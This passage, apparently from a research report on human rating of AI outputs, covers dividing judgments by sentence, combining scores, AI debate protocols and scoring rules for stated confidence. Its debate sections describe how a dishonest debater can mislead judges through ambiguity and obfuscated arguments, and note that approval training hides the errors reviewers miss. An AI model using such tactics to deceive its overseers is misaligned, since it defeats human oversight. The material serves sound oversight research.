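Division raised agreement on correctness but sharply lowered agreement on relevance. Bologna and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a physician can usually check a factual sentence on its own, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Judging whether an answer explains the risks is harder still, because the rater has to think of warnings the answer left out. The researchers suggest trying a checklist of risks. The consistency figures come from too few answers to support a conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that dividing a question also makes each rater more consistent.

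The high agreement on correctness can't show that the physicians caught the errors. Nearly all the sentences were correct, with average ratings between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for the three sources, and this version of kappa uses the same figure for chance agreement however lopsided the ratings are. Two people who marked a random 97% of sentences as correct without reading them would get a kappa of about 0.91 on a three-point scale, though the physicians surely did better than that.

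Krishna and colleagues provide some independent support. When their raters checked summaries phrase by phrase, the final scores varied between raters by 7.8 points out of 100 on average, compared with 14.0 when raters scored whole summaries. Some of this gain comes from averaging many small judgments, which lets individual slips cancel out, so dividing helps even if no single judgment improves.

Dividing the judgment also changed which source scored highest. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.92 to 0.98 and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The physicians wrote the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. If so, rating by sentence corrected a bias. But a short answer can also leave out something important, and rating the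 correctness of each sentence won't reveal the omission.

### Rating only some of the sentences

Rating sentence by sentence took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Rating only three sentences would take about as long as rating the whole answer, and Bologna and colleagues found that scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six. Some correlation is inevitable, though, because the three sentences are among the six.

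Sampling works better for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular answer is safe. Suppose an answer has eight sentences and one of them is dangerous. A rater who sees three sentences at random will miss it 62.5% of the time, and one who sees six will miss it 25% of the time. Over hundreds of answers, the developer can still estimate how often each system makes dangerous errors. But when a patient is about to read an answer, somebody has to check every sentence. Krishna and colleagues also warn that partial rating may miss problems in texts with very few errors, such as those good models produce.

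### The workload that raters report

At the end of the study, the physicians filled in a questionnaire based on the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a standard measure of how demanding a task feels. These are their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Physical demand | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Time pressure | 3.83 | 3.50 |
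| Success at the task | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 |

The physicians found rating by sentence harder work but less frustrating. With only six people, a half-point difference in the average could come from one person's score changing by three points, so the pattern is only suggestive. The physicians also found the instructions for rating by sentence harder to follow, and were no more confident in their ratings.

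A designer who uses this questionnaire in a pilot should look at the six answers separately. In the original version, people weight the six parts by their own sources of workload to produce a total, according to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025). A "raw" version omits the weights. With or without weights, a total would hide the most useful finding here, that effort and frustration moved in opposite directions.

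### What raters miss when they see only pieces

The clearest evidence of what human raters miss when a long judgment is divided comes from research on machine translation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators compared human and machine translations for accuracy of meaning. They had no significant preference when judging single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when judging whole documents. A follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), gives an example in which the machine called the same cultural festival by two different names in consecutive sentences. A rater who saw only the second sentence would have had trouble spotting the error.

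True statements can also give a false account when combined. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in accurate summaries so that they implied the wrong causes. In one example, a man seems to become violent because his partner went out with someone else, when the violence came first. They tested whether automated checkers could tell the true summaries from the rearranged ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100. One language model scored 50.5 when it was used to check facts one at a time and 64.2, still a poor score, when it read the whole text. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a related problem in which a model combines true facts about different people with the same name into one false biography.

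Neither of those studies tested human raters, who may notice a strange story even in a list of claims. But a rater who sees only isolated claims has lost the same information as the checker. In a medical answer, one sentence might recommend paracetamol and another a cold remedy that also contains it. Taking both could be dangerous, even if each suggestion is fine separately. DxHF reduces this risk by keeping the claims in their original order by default and the full answers available. Still, Shi and colleagues say it isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one of their participants warned that people might stop reading the text as a whole. *SoK* (2026), a review of fact-checking methods, calls the evidence on splitting claims mixed, because splitting adds its own errors.

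### Putting the scores back together

When a rater makes one overall choice, the rater decides how much each quality matters. When a rater gives separate scores, the developer decides, usually with a weighted sum. Suppose a rater gives these scores on the original painkiller form:

| | Correctness | Relevance | Explanation of risks | Equal weights | Safety-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
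| Answer A | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.33 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.00 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, A wins. The safety-first weights are 0.3 for correctness, 0.1 for relevance and 0.6 for risks, so A gets 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.3, and B gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.5. B now wins, although the rater's scores are the same. If correctness and relevance share the remaining weight equally, B wins once the weight on risks passes 0.4, which is not far above the one-third it has under equal weights. The developer can therefore pick a winner that the rater would reject, even if every score is truthful.

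Equal weights aren't neutral either. If nearly all answers score 6 or 7 for correctness but anywhere from 1 to 7 for relevance, relevance will decide most comparisons.

In any weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. To stop charm from making up for danger, a developer can set a minimum score instead, such as 5 for risks, which would rule out A whatever its other scores. Bologna and colleagues used rules of this kind. They counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and passed it on risks if any sentence mentioned them. The rule for correctness is suitably strict, but the rule for risks would pass an answer that mentions a minor side effect and omits a fatal one.

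*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaced a single overall preference with two separate questions. Crowdworkers chose which response was more helpful and which was more harmful. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers then trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, and tested two ways of combining the predictions to train an AI system. The first, subtracting harm from helpfulness at a fixed rate, worked poorly at all seven rates they tried. Very high or low rates improved one quality but worsened the other, and moderate rates still did worse than the second method, which maximized helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. It increased the penalty for harm while the system exceeded the limit and reduced it once the system complied. GPT-4 judged this comparison,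 so it is weaker evidence about human preferences than the agreement figures.

Another way is to let raters combine the errors they find into an overall judgment. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had raters mark each error in a translation as major or minor and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. They compared these scores with those from a common formula that subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The formula penalizes long texts, since repeating a text doubles its penalty, and it counts a mistake twice if the rater marks it in two places.

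The raters' overall scores ranked the translation systems closer to an expert benchmark than the formula did when applied to the same raters' error marks. The overall scores put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the benchmark, as many as a slower method in which specialists also classify every error. Scores given without any error marking did noticeably worse. Marking errors and then scoring is now one of two standard methods at WMT, the main evaluation campaign for machine translation, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). Raters marked 561,481 errors this way in the 2026 campaign, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

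### When to divide

Dividing a judgment makes sense when the text is long and the rater can judge each piece mostly independently of the rest, as with factual correctness or whether a summary matches its source. It won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge even one sentence. Relevance, tone, coherence and overall impression are better judged once, for the whole text. Dividing may not be worth the effort for short answers, and some DxHF users found the extra information distracting in simple comparisons.

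Asking raters to judge both the individual sentences and the whole answer is best when a missed error would be serious and the developer also needs to know which answer is better overall. On the painkiller form, a pharmacist should check every sentence, then reread the whole answer for dangerous combinations before giving the correctness score. Entry 1, the choice between A and B, should remain a judgment of the full answers.

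The developer should also set any weights or minimum scores before seeing which model they favor. If the rater's overall choice then differs from the answer with the higher combined score, someone should reread both answers. The rater may have missed an error, an answer may be worse as a whole than the scores for its parts suggest, or the rater may have weighted the parts differently from the developer.

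## Asking about work the rater cannot fully check

Few raters can check a thousand-line program or a research report as fully as a pharmacist can check an answer about painkillers, especially if the system that wrote it draws on knowledge they lack. They can read the work carefully, sincerely approve of it and still be wrong. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell attribute such errors to biases, missing specialist knowledge and limited time to reason. They still think the questions raters get wrong have right answers, which are roughly what people would say if they knew everything relevant, could think for as long as they liked and had help to avoid their biases.

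That is a much higher standard than truthfulness, and paying raters to be honest won't help them reach it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training a model for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a coding model makes ten kinds of mistake and raters notice eight of them. Training discourages those eight, so approval rises, but the two kinds that raters miss remain.

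The usual proposal is to replace the hard question with smaller ones that a person can answer. An AI assistant can find evidence for the rater or do parts of the task. Or two AI models can debate, each arguing for a different answer, while the rater, whom researchers call the judge, decides which one won.

### One claim, followed to the end

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code and the other reviews it. Their debate could go like this:

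1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder works through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder says.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version, which the documentation doesn't describe.

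The rater now has to find out which version the production system runs. That takes a minute and doesn't require understanding the rest of the program. With a claim-by-claim interface, the rater still has to weigh all the claims.

One small fact can decide a debate because the debaters chose the line of argument that led to it. When both are trained to win, the reviewer attacks the weakest point it can find, while the coder gives its best defense. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a debate about whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, which is decided by whether a passport will arrive in time. If both debaters are skilled, the result of that one line of argument is evidence that the others would have ended the same way.

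This reasoning fails if the debaters overlook good arguments, or if the rater gets the last step wrong. Irving and Askell suspect that raters above a certain level of ability would follow arguments they couldn't have thought of themselves, but that below that level the debaters would win by playing on the raters' biases. They give no data for this.

### When a word changes its meaning

Early experiments used people as debaters because AI models weren't yet good enough. *Writeup* describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019, in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had one person honestly defend the right answer to a tricky physics question and another defend a wrong one. They wanted raters to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated raters who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged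 questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore limited each round to one disputed claim and had the rater judge the whole debate by its last round.

Narrowing the question made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If the opponent disputes the second count, the debater says that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent disputes the addition, the debater says that "between" excludes 5, so nothing has been counted twice. Each part looks sound to a rater who sees it alone. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air bubble inside it and sometimes didn't, and debaters had only 250 characters to clarify which they meant.

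The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't adjust its answer. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the argument counts 5 twice. If it says the range excludes 5, the only prime left is 7. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the rater. Copying an AI model is easy, but with human debaters the team needed substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room before the debate starts.

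Cross-examination relies on the rater to recognize contradictions in the text. Under the rules, the rater must also assume that at least one debater is completely honest and accept whatever both debaters agree on. This helps the rater because catching a lie is easier than weighing two cases. But if the debaters are copies of one model with the same false belief, a rater who follows the rules will accept that belief. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice. AISI notes that more recent experiments with people have left it out, and asks whether the benefit can be reproduced.

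### When nobody can find the flaw

Cross-examination works when the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test can prove that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without finding the factors, which is a much harder problem. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that there is a mistake somewhere in the honest proof.

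Barnes and Christiano doubt this particular trick would fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. But they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. Checking a few steps at random helps little, just as rating a few sentences of a medical answer can miss the dangerous one.

Raters can't reject arguments just for being long either, because honest ones are also long. When researchers had written out less than half of one honest argument, it already contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, raters often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. Even if each claim is 99% likely to be true, the chance that 30 independent claims are all true is only 74%.

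Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which removes the need to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both claims middling probabilities. The prover also can't identify the false claim, so it can't reliably show that either probability is wrong. If neither model can find a flaw in the estimates, the estimator wins.

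This protection also lets an estimator defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many claims. If the estimator lowers the probability of each of the 30 claims from 99% to 97%, the chance that they are all true drops from 74% to 40%. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only to stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the claims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. A coder could meet this condition by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test matter little. If the only efficient argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones.

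The proofs also treat human judgment as an oracle, a source whose answer to each small question counts as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects to this assumption in earlier proofs about debate because a person may carry out a check wrongly. Its own guarantees depend on two error rates that the designer has to supply: how often the check itself lets a false claim through, and how often the person makes a mistake in doing it.

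The alignment team at UK AISI has suggested a weaker assumption, that raters are wrong on some small share of questions and nobody knows which. Suppose a debate depends on 50 small judgments and raters get 2% of them, or one, wrong. The protocol would check whether reversing any one judgment could change the result and, if so, report the answer as uncertain. This would stop debaters from winning by steering the argument towards a question that raters reliably get wrong.

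### How people do as judges of a debate

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), raters answered questions about a story that they couldn't read but the debaters could. Raters were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. When AI models of the time took these roles, raters were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

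Newer models have done better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged 121 factual claims before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics it was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

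Part of this advantage comes from how consultancy works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give can make consultancy look weaker than it is. In Rahman and colleagues' study, raters ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If raters reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, a rough estimate is that consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time.

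Debate is therefore most useful when the developer has little reason to trust the adviser. When a lone consultant argued against raters who had started with the right answer, half of them gave it up.

The largest recent experiment with people had more modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person saw only one exchange, in which Claude Opus 4.5 acted as debater or consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

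Since each question had two possible answers, guessing would score 50%. A debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%, about half of the improvement. With only 80 to 90 people in each group, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be chance. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing, so it's unclear how much they learned about the topic.

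### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant is simpler to build than a debate, but raters may copy its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

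The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, with a separate group of workers for each. Individual accuracy improved significantly only when workers saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. The table compares workers who had no help with those who saw this evidence.

| | No help | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences the AI judged correctly | 71.3% | 79.3% |
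| Sentences the AI judged wrongly | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, workers did significantly worse than those without help. Showing two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, had no detectable effect either way. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with evidence-only help and majority voting on the difficult sentences.

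In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A developer can't test an assistant once and assume that it will keep helping.

Breaking the task into smaller questions doesn't stop raters from copying the AI if the AI also answers those questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built DxHF, reports 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters worked alone. Others saw either up to three candidate answers with reasons or a list of subtasks in which the AI had filled in the answers it was confident about.

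Overall accuracy hardly changed. The majority answer was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on questions that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. With help, raters were better at agreeing with the AI when it was right but worse at correcting it when it was wrong, and correcting it is the main reason to have human raters. On one set of questions, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. The researchers caution that they didn't design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, but the drop is large and appears with both kinds of help.

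A designer should separately measure how an AI assistant affects raters on items where the assistant is known to be wrong. For the painkiller answers, the interface could show the pharmacist the relevant passage from the drug's label without the AI's opinion of it.

### Rater error as a design problem

AISI treats all of this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that people's separate decisions lead to a good result. Economists usually apply it to people who may hide what they know. In AISI's version, the raters may hide nothing and still all be wrong in the same direction. Payment is then only one thing a designer can adjust. AISI also wants to know how best to use raters' time, their confidence, their discussions with each other and help from AI.

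Giving raters more time may improve each rating, but the developer gets fewer of them. Suppose five raters spend two minutes each on an item and are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, so one rater who spends all ten minutes would have to be right more often than that to be the better choice. But if the same confident tone misleads all five, the vote adds almost nothing, and the single rater only has to beat 60%. AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly on very hard items as well as very easy ones, since extra thought is wasted on both, and asks whether raters can tell which items deserve more time.

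Carro and colleagues provide some evidence on AISI's question of whether raters should talk before they answer. They had groups of two to four people discuss a debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When raters voted without talking, the votes were right 62.5% of the time, about the same as the individuals in the discussion groups, so the main advantage of voting is that it saves time. The researchers favor voting for a different reason, which is that it produced a bigger improvement over the groups' starting point.

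The effect of small changes in the input is the least explored of these questions. AISI notes that oversight methods must give similar results for similar inputs, and that it may be impossible to prove that they do. It proposes experiments in which people judge slightly altered versions of the same material. A designer could reword one claim, or swap the order of the debaters, and count how often the decision changes. These tests matter most for prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee of success covers only stable arguments. AISI lists this method as still needing a trial with human participants.

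## Paying for a stated probability, and whether to explain the payment rule

The developer removed the confidence percentage from the painkiller form because it had no clear use for the number, but a developer can use confidence to decide which answers need a pharmacist's review. Jain and colleagues did something similar when they sent people the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. A developer can also use confidence to weight training labels, so that hesitant choices affect the model less than sure ones.

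### Confidence as a training weight

Normally a choice of A counts as a full vote for A, however sure the rater was. The rater's stated confidence can instead be used to split the vote. If a rater is 80% sure of A, then A gets 0.8 of a vote and B gets 0.2, and training pushes the reward model's predicted probability for A towards 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the rater is 80% sure but cautiously writes 70%, the difference falls by almost two-fifths, to 0.85.

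Splitting the vote has a flaw even when raters are honest. If A and B are identical except for a typo in B, a rater may be 99% sure that A is better but think it is only slightly better. The formula turns that 99% into a very large reward difference, 4.6, because it treats confidence that A is better as a large difference in quality.

A developer can avoid that mistake by keeping the label as A and weighting the pair in training by the rater's confidence, from zero at 50% to full weight at 100%. An answer of 80% then gets a weight of 0.6 and an answer of 70% gets 0.4, so a rater who believes 80% but cautiously says 70% still reduces the pair's weight by a third. Raters who are habitually sure of themselves also get more influence over the model. Both methods therefore depend on raters stating the probability they believe, and the obvious way to encourage that is to pay them for it.

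### A rule that pays most for the true belief

Payment for a probability needs an event that will turn out one way or the other. Suppose a panel of pharmacists will later check answer A for factual errors, and the rater has to state the probability q that they will find none. The binarized scoring rule offers a fixed prize, and q sets the chance of winning it:

- If the panel finds no error, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)².
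- If the panel finds an error, the chance is 1 − q².

Call the rater's real belief p. The overall chance of the prize is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each outcome is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out and regrouping turns this into 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The rater can change only the last term, which is zero when q = p and otherwise lowers the chance of winning by (q − p)². The rater therefore does best by reporting honestly.

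The table shows what each report earns, with the last column worked out for a rater who believes 80%.

| Report | Chance of prize if no error | Chance of prize if error | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. That is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8, and less than half a cent if the prize is 40 cents.

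An older version, the quadratic scoring rule, pays the same amounts in money. This gives people who dislike risk a reason to report a probability nearer 50%, since that makes their earnings steadier. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, replaced the varying sum with a varying chance of a fixed prize, so that people do best by reporting their true belief, whatever their attitude to risk. The proof still assumes that people can combine their own 80% belief about the answer with the 96% or 36% chance of winning the prize that follows.

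Someone who looks at the middle columns without combining them will think it's better to move from 80% to 70%, because that gives up 5 points in the likely outcome and gains 15 in the unlikely one. Healy shows that no scoring rule can remove this temptation. For honesty to be best at a belief of 80%, a slightly higher report must lose four times as much in the unlikely outcome as it gains in the likely one, because the likely outcome is four times as probable. Among rules that pay in chances of a fixed prize, any alternative to the binarized quadratic rule has a weaker penalty for small misreports at some belief, so changing the formula can't make the penalty steeper at every belief.

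A price list elicits the same belief through a series of simple choices. Each row offers a choice between the prize if the panel finds no error and the prize with a stated chance: 1% in the first row, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. A rater who believes there is an 80% chance that the panel will find no error should bet on the answer until the stated chance passes 80%, then switch. The computer picks one row at random and pays according to the rater's choice in that row. A rater who lies about the switching point accepts the worse option in some rows. The rater only has to know which of two options is better and never has to combine chances. The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport is half as large, (q − p)²/2.

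### Reporting a number that is already on the screen

These rules are hard to test because nobody can see a person's real belief. Danz and colleagues got around this by telling participants the right answer. In each of ten rounds, students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance, such as 8 in 10, that the computer had selected the red one. They then used a slider to state the probability that the selected urn was red. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the $8 prize should have repeated the number they had just read. The researchers counted any other answer as a false report.

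All participants were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize. They were split into groups of about 60 that differed in how much else they knew about the payment. One group had a description of the rule in words, saw the two chances of winning change as they moved the slider, and got feedback after each round. Another group also had a calculator that combined the chances for them. A third had only the description, and a fourth had no details at all.

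| What participants knew | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | Of those, reports shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, live figures and feedback | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that honesty pays | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

(The last two columns are both shares of all reports made when the true chance wasn't 50%.)

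Both groups that saw live payoff figures misreported more often than the two groups that didn't, even when they had a calculator. The gap between the full-information group and the group without details is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the calculator's overall improvement could be (p = 0.130). Of the people with full information, 15% gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those without details.

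False reports in the full-information group were off by 17 points on average. Even when Danz and colleagues counted errors of up to 5 points as truthful, the false-report rate for chances other than 50% was 40.6%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported. Some participants explained their answers in a questionnaire afterwards. One had noticed that answering 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up, and mostly gave that answer.

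The researchers compared the groups and estimated that about 38% of the false reports came from the task itself, including confusion, and about 25% from trouble combining the chances, which the calculator helped with. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, perhaps because people wanted a decent chance of winning either way.

Another 60 people started with no details of the payment rule, but after each round they saw what chance of winning their answers had earned. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This is the most worrying result for a rating project, because raters answer hundreds of items and have good reason to study how they are paid.

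A rater has to form a belief rather than read it off the screen, and two other parts of the study come closer to that. After the first guess in each round, participants saw one ball drawn from the selected urn, then another, and revised their answer each time. Few people can do this calculation exactly, and only 6.9% of the answers that required it were right. The pull towards the middle remained. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, people with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people without details.

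The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment on competition, in which students added numbers and then estimated their chance of having come first in a group of four. Like a rater's confidence, this estimate is a belief about one's own performance. Among students who weren't given details of the payment, men's estimates were 15 points higher than those of women who had performed equally well (p = 0.005). Among students who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been chance. The payment information had hidden a real difference between people, and the researchers couldn't recover it from the distorted answers. A developer who weights labels by confidence needs this kind of difference to distinguish raters who are sure from those who aren't.

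### Two tests of a payment rule

A rule is behaviorally incentive compatible if its incentives lead real people, and not only ideal maximizers, to answer truthfully. Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions:

1. Telling people about the incentives should make truthful answers more common.
2. When people see the bare incentives and choose among them, most should pick the option that the theory says is best.

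The binarized rule failed the first condition in the urn experiment. In a test of the second, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets that offered the same chances of winning as the rule, with no mention of beliefs or honesty. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and people knew the chance that the red one would count. When that chance was 20%, half chose a pair too close to the middle and another fifth chose one too close to the nearer extreme, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When it was 30%, no more than 43% did. Most people didn't want what the rule assumes they want, even when there was no question to misunderstand.

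The older quadratic rule also failed the first condition in an online test, where 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. Danz and colleagues say in their 2024 review that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

Attempts to check the urn result have added little so far. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. That makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment based on the UK National Lottery and hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference, but the final sample was eight, too few to draw a conclusion.

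### Listening to people decide

The most serious contrary evidence comes from two economists who found a way to overhear people's reasoning. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, had students answer 11 questions alone and also in pairs, where the partners discussed each answer by text and had to agree on a number. If a pair believed 60% but reported 50% to improve its odds, the chat would probably show it. There were 122 students under the binarized rule, 122 under a price list and 63 who knew only that honesty pays. These are the error rates for pairs on four of the questions:

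| Question | Binarized rule | Price list | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-in-20 chance | 0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| A coin flip | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0% |
| An urn-style problem with one clue | 59.5% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| An urn-style problem with two clues | 94.7% | 93.5% | 100% |

Nearly everyone told the truth on the easy questions when they could see the full payment rule. Most pairs got the problems with clues wrong, but pairs who weren't given the rule's details did no better, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the errors. The chats suggest that the pairs were confused and made mistakes.

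Two people read the transcripts and found that pairs departed from a belief they had stated in only 8 of 671 answers under the binarized rule and 3 of 671 under the price list. Playing with the payoff calculator was more common. Under the binarized rule, 18 of the 61 pairs either did this or departed from a stated belief at least once, compared with 5 of 61 under the price list. Healy and Kagel noticed that people turned to the calculator when they had no idea of the answer, which is a reason to worry about showing one to raters whose questions are too hard for them.

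Working in pairs probably made people more honest, since it is awkward to propose a number you have just said is wrong. Students answering alone got the coin flip wrong 15.2% of the time under the binarized rule. The easy questions also left little room for answers to shift towards the middle. At a belief of 60%, reporting 50% gains 11 points in the unlikely outcome but loses 9 in the likely one, a much less favorable trade than at 80%. The distortion in the urn experiment was strongest at 20% and 80%, which these questions didn't test.

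Healy and Kagel attribute much of the disagreement to the interface. The urn experiment used a slider, which makes exact answers awkward to enter, and the payoff figures beneath it changed with every movement. The display of the true probability was small and easy to overlook. In the chat study, people typed a number. An online follow-up, with about 100 people in each of five versions, led Healy and Kagel to conclude that the urn result is sensitive to the interface, though they insist that the follow-up shouldn't be read as a failed replication because so many details differed. The slider alone can't explain the urn result, since the group without details used the same slider and made half as many false reports. The changing payoff figures are a more likely cause.

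Surprisingly, most students answering alone told the truth even under a rule designed to reward lying. Under this linear rule, a person who reports probability q wins a prize with chance q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Someone who believes 60% has a 52% chance of winning by reporting 60%, and a 60% chance by reporting 100%. Yet 89.8% of students answering alone reported 60%, and only two people reported 100%. One student who had worked out that an extreme report gave a better chance of winning still agreed to a partner's honest 30% on the next question.

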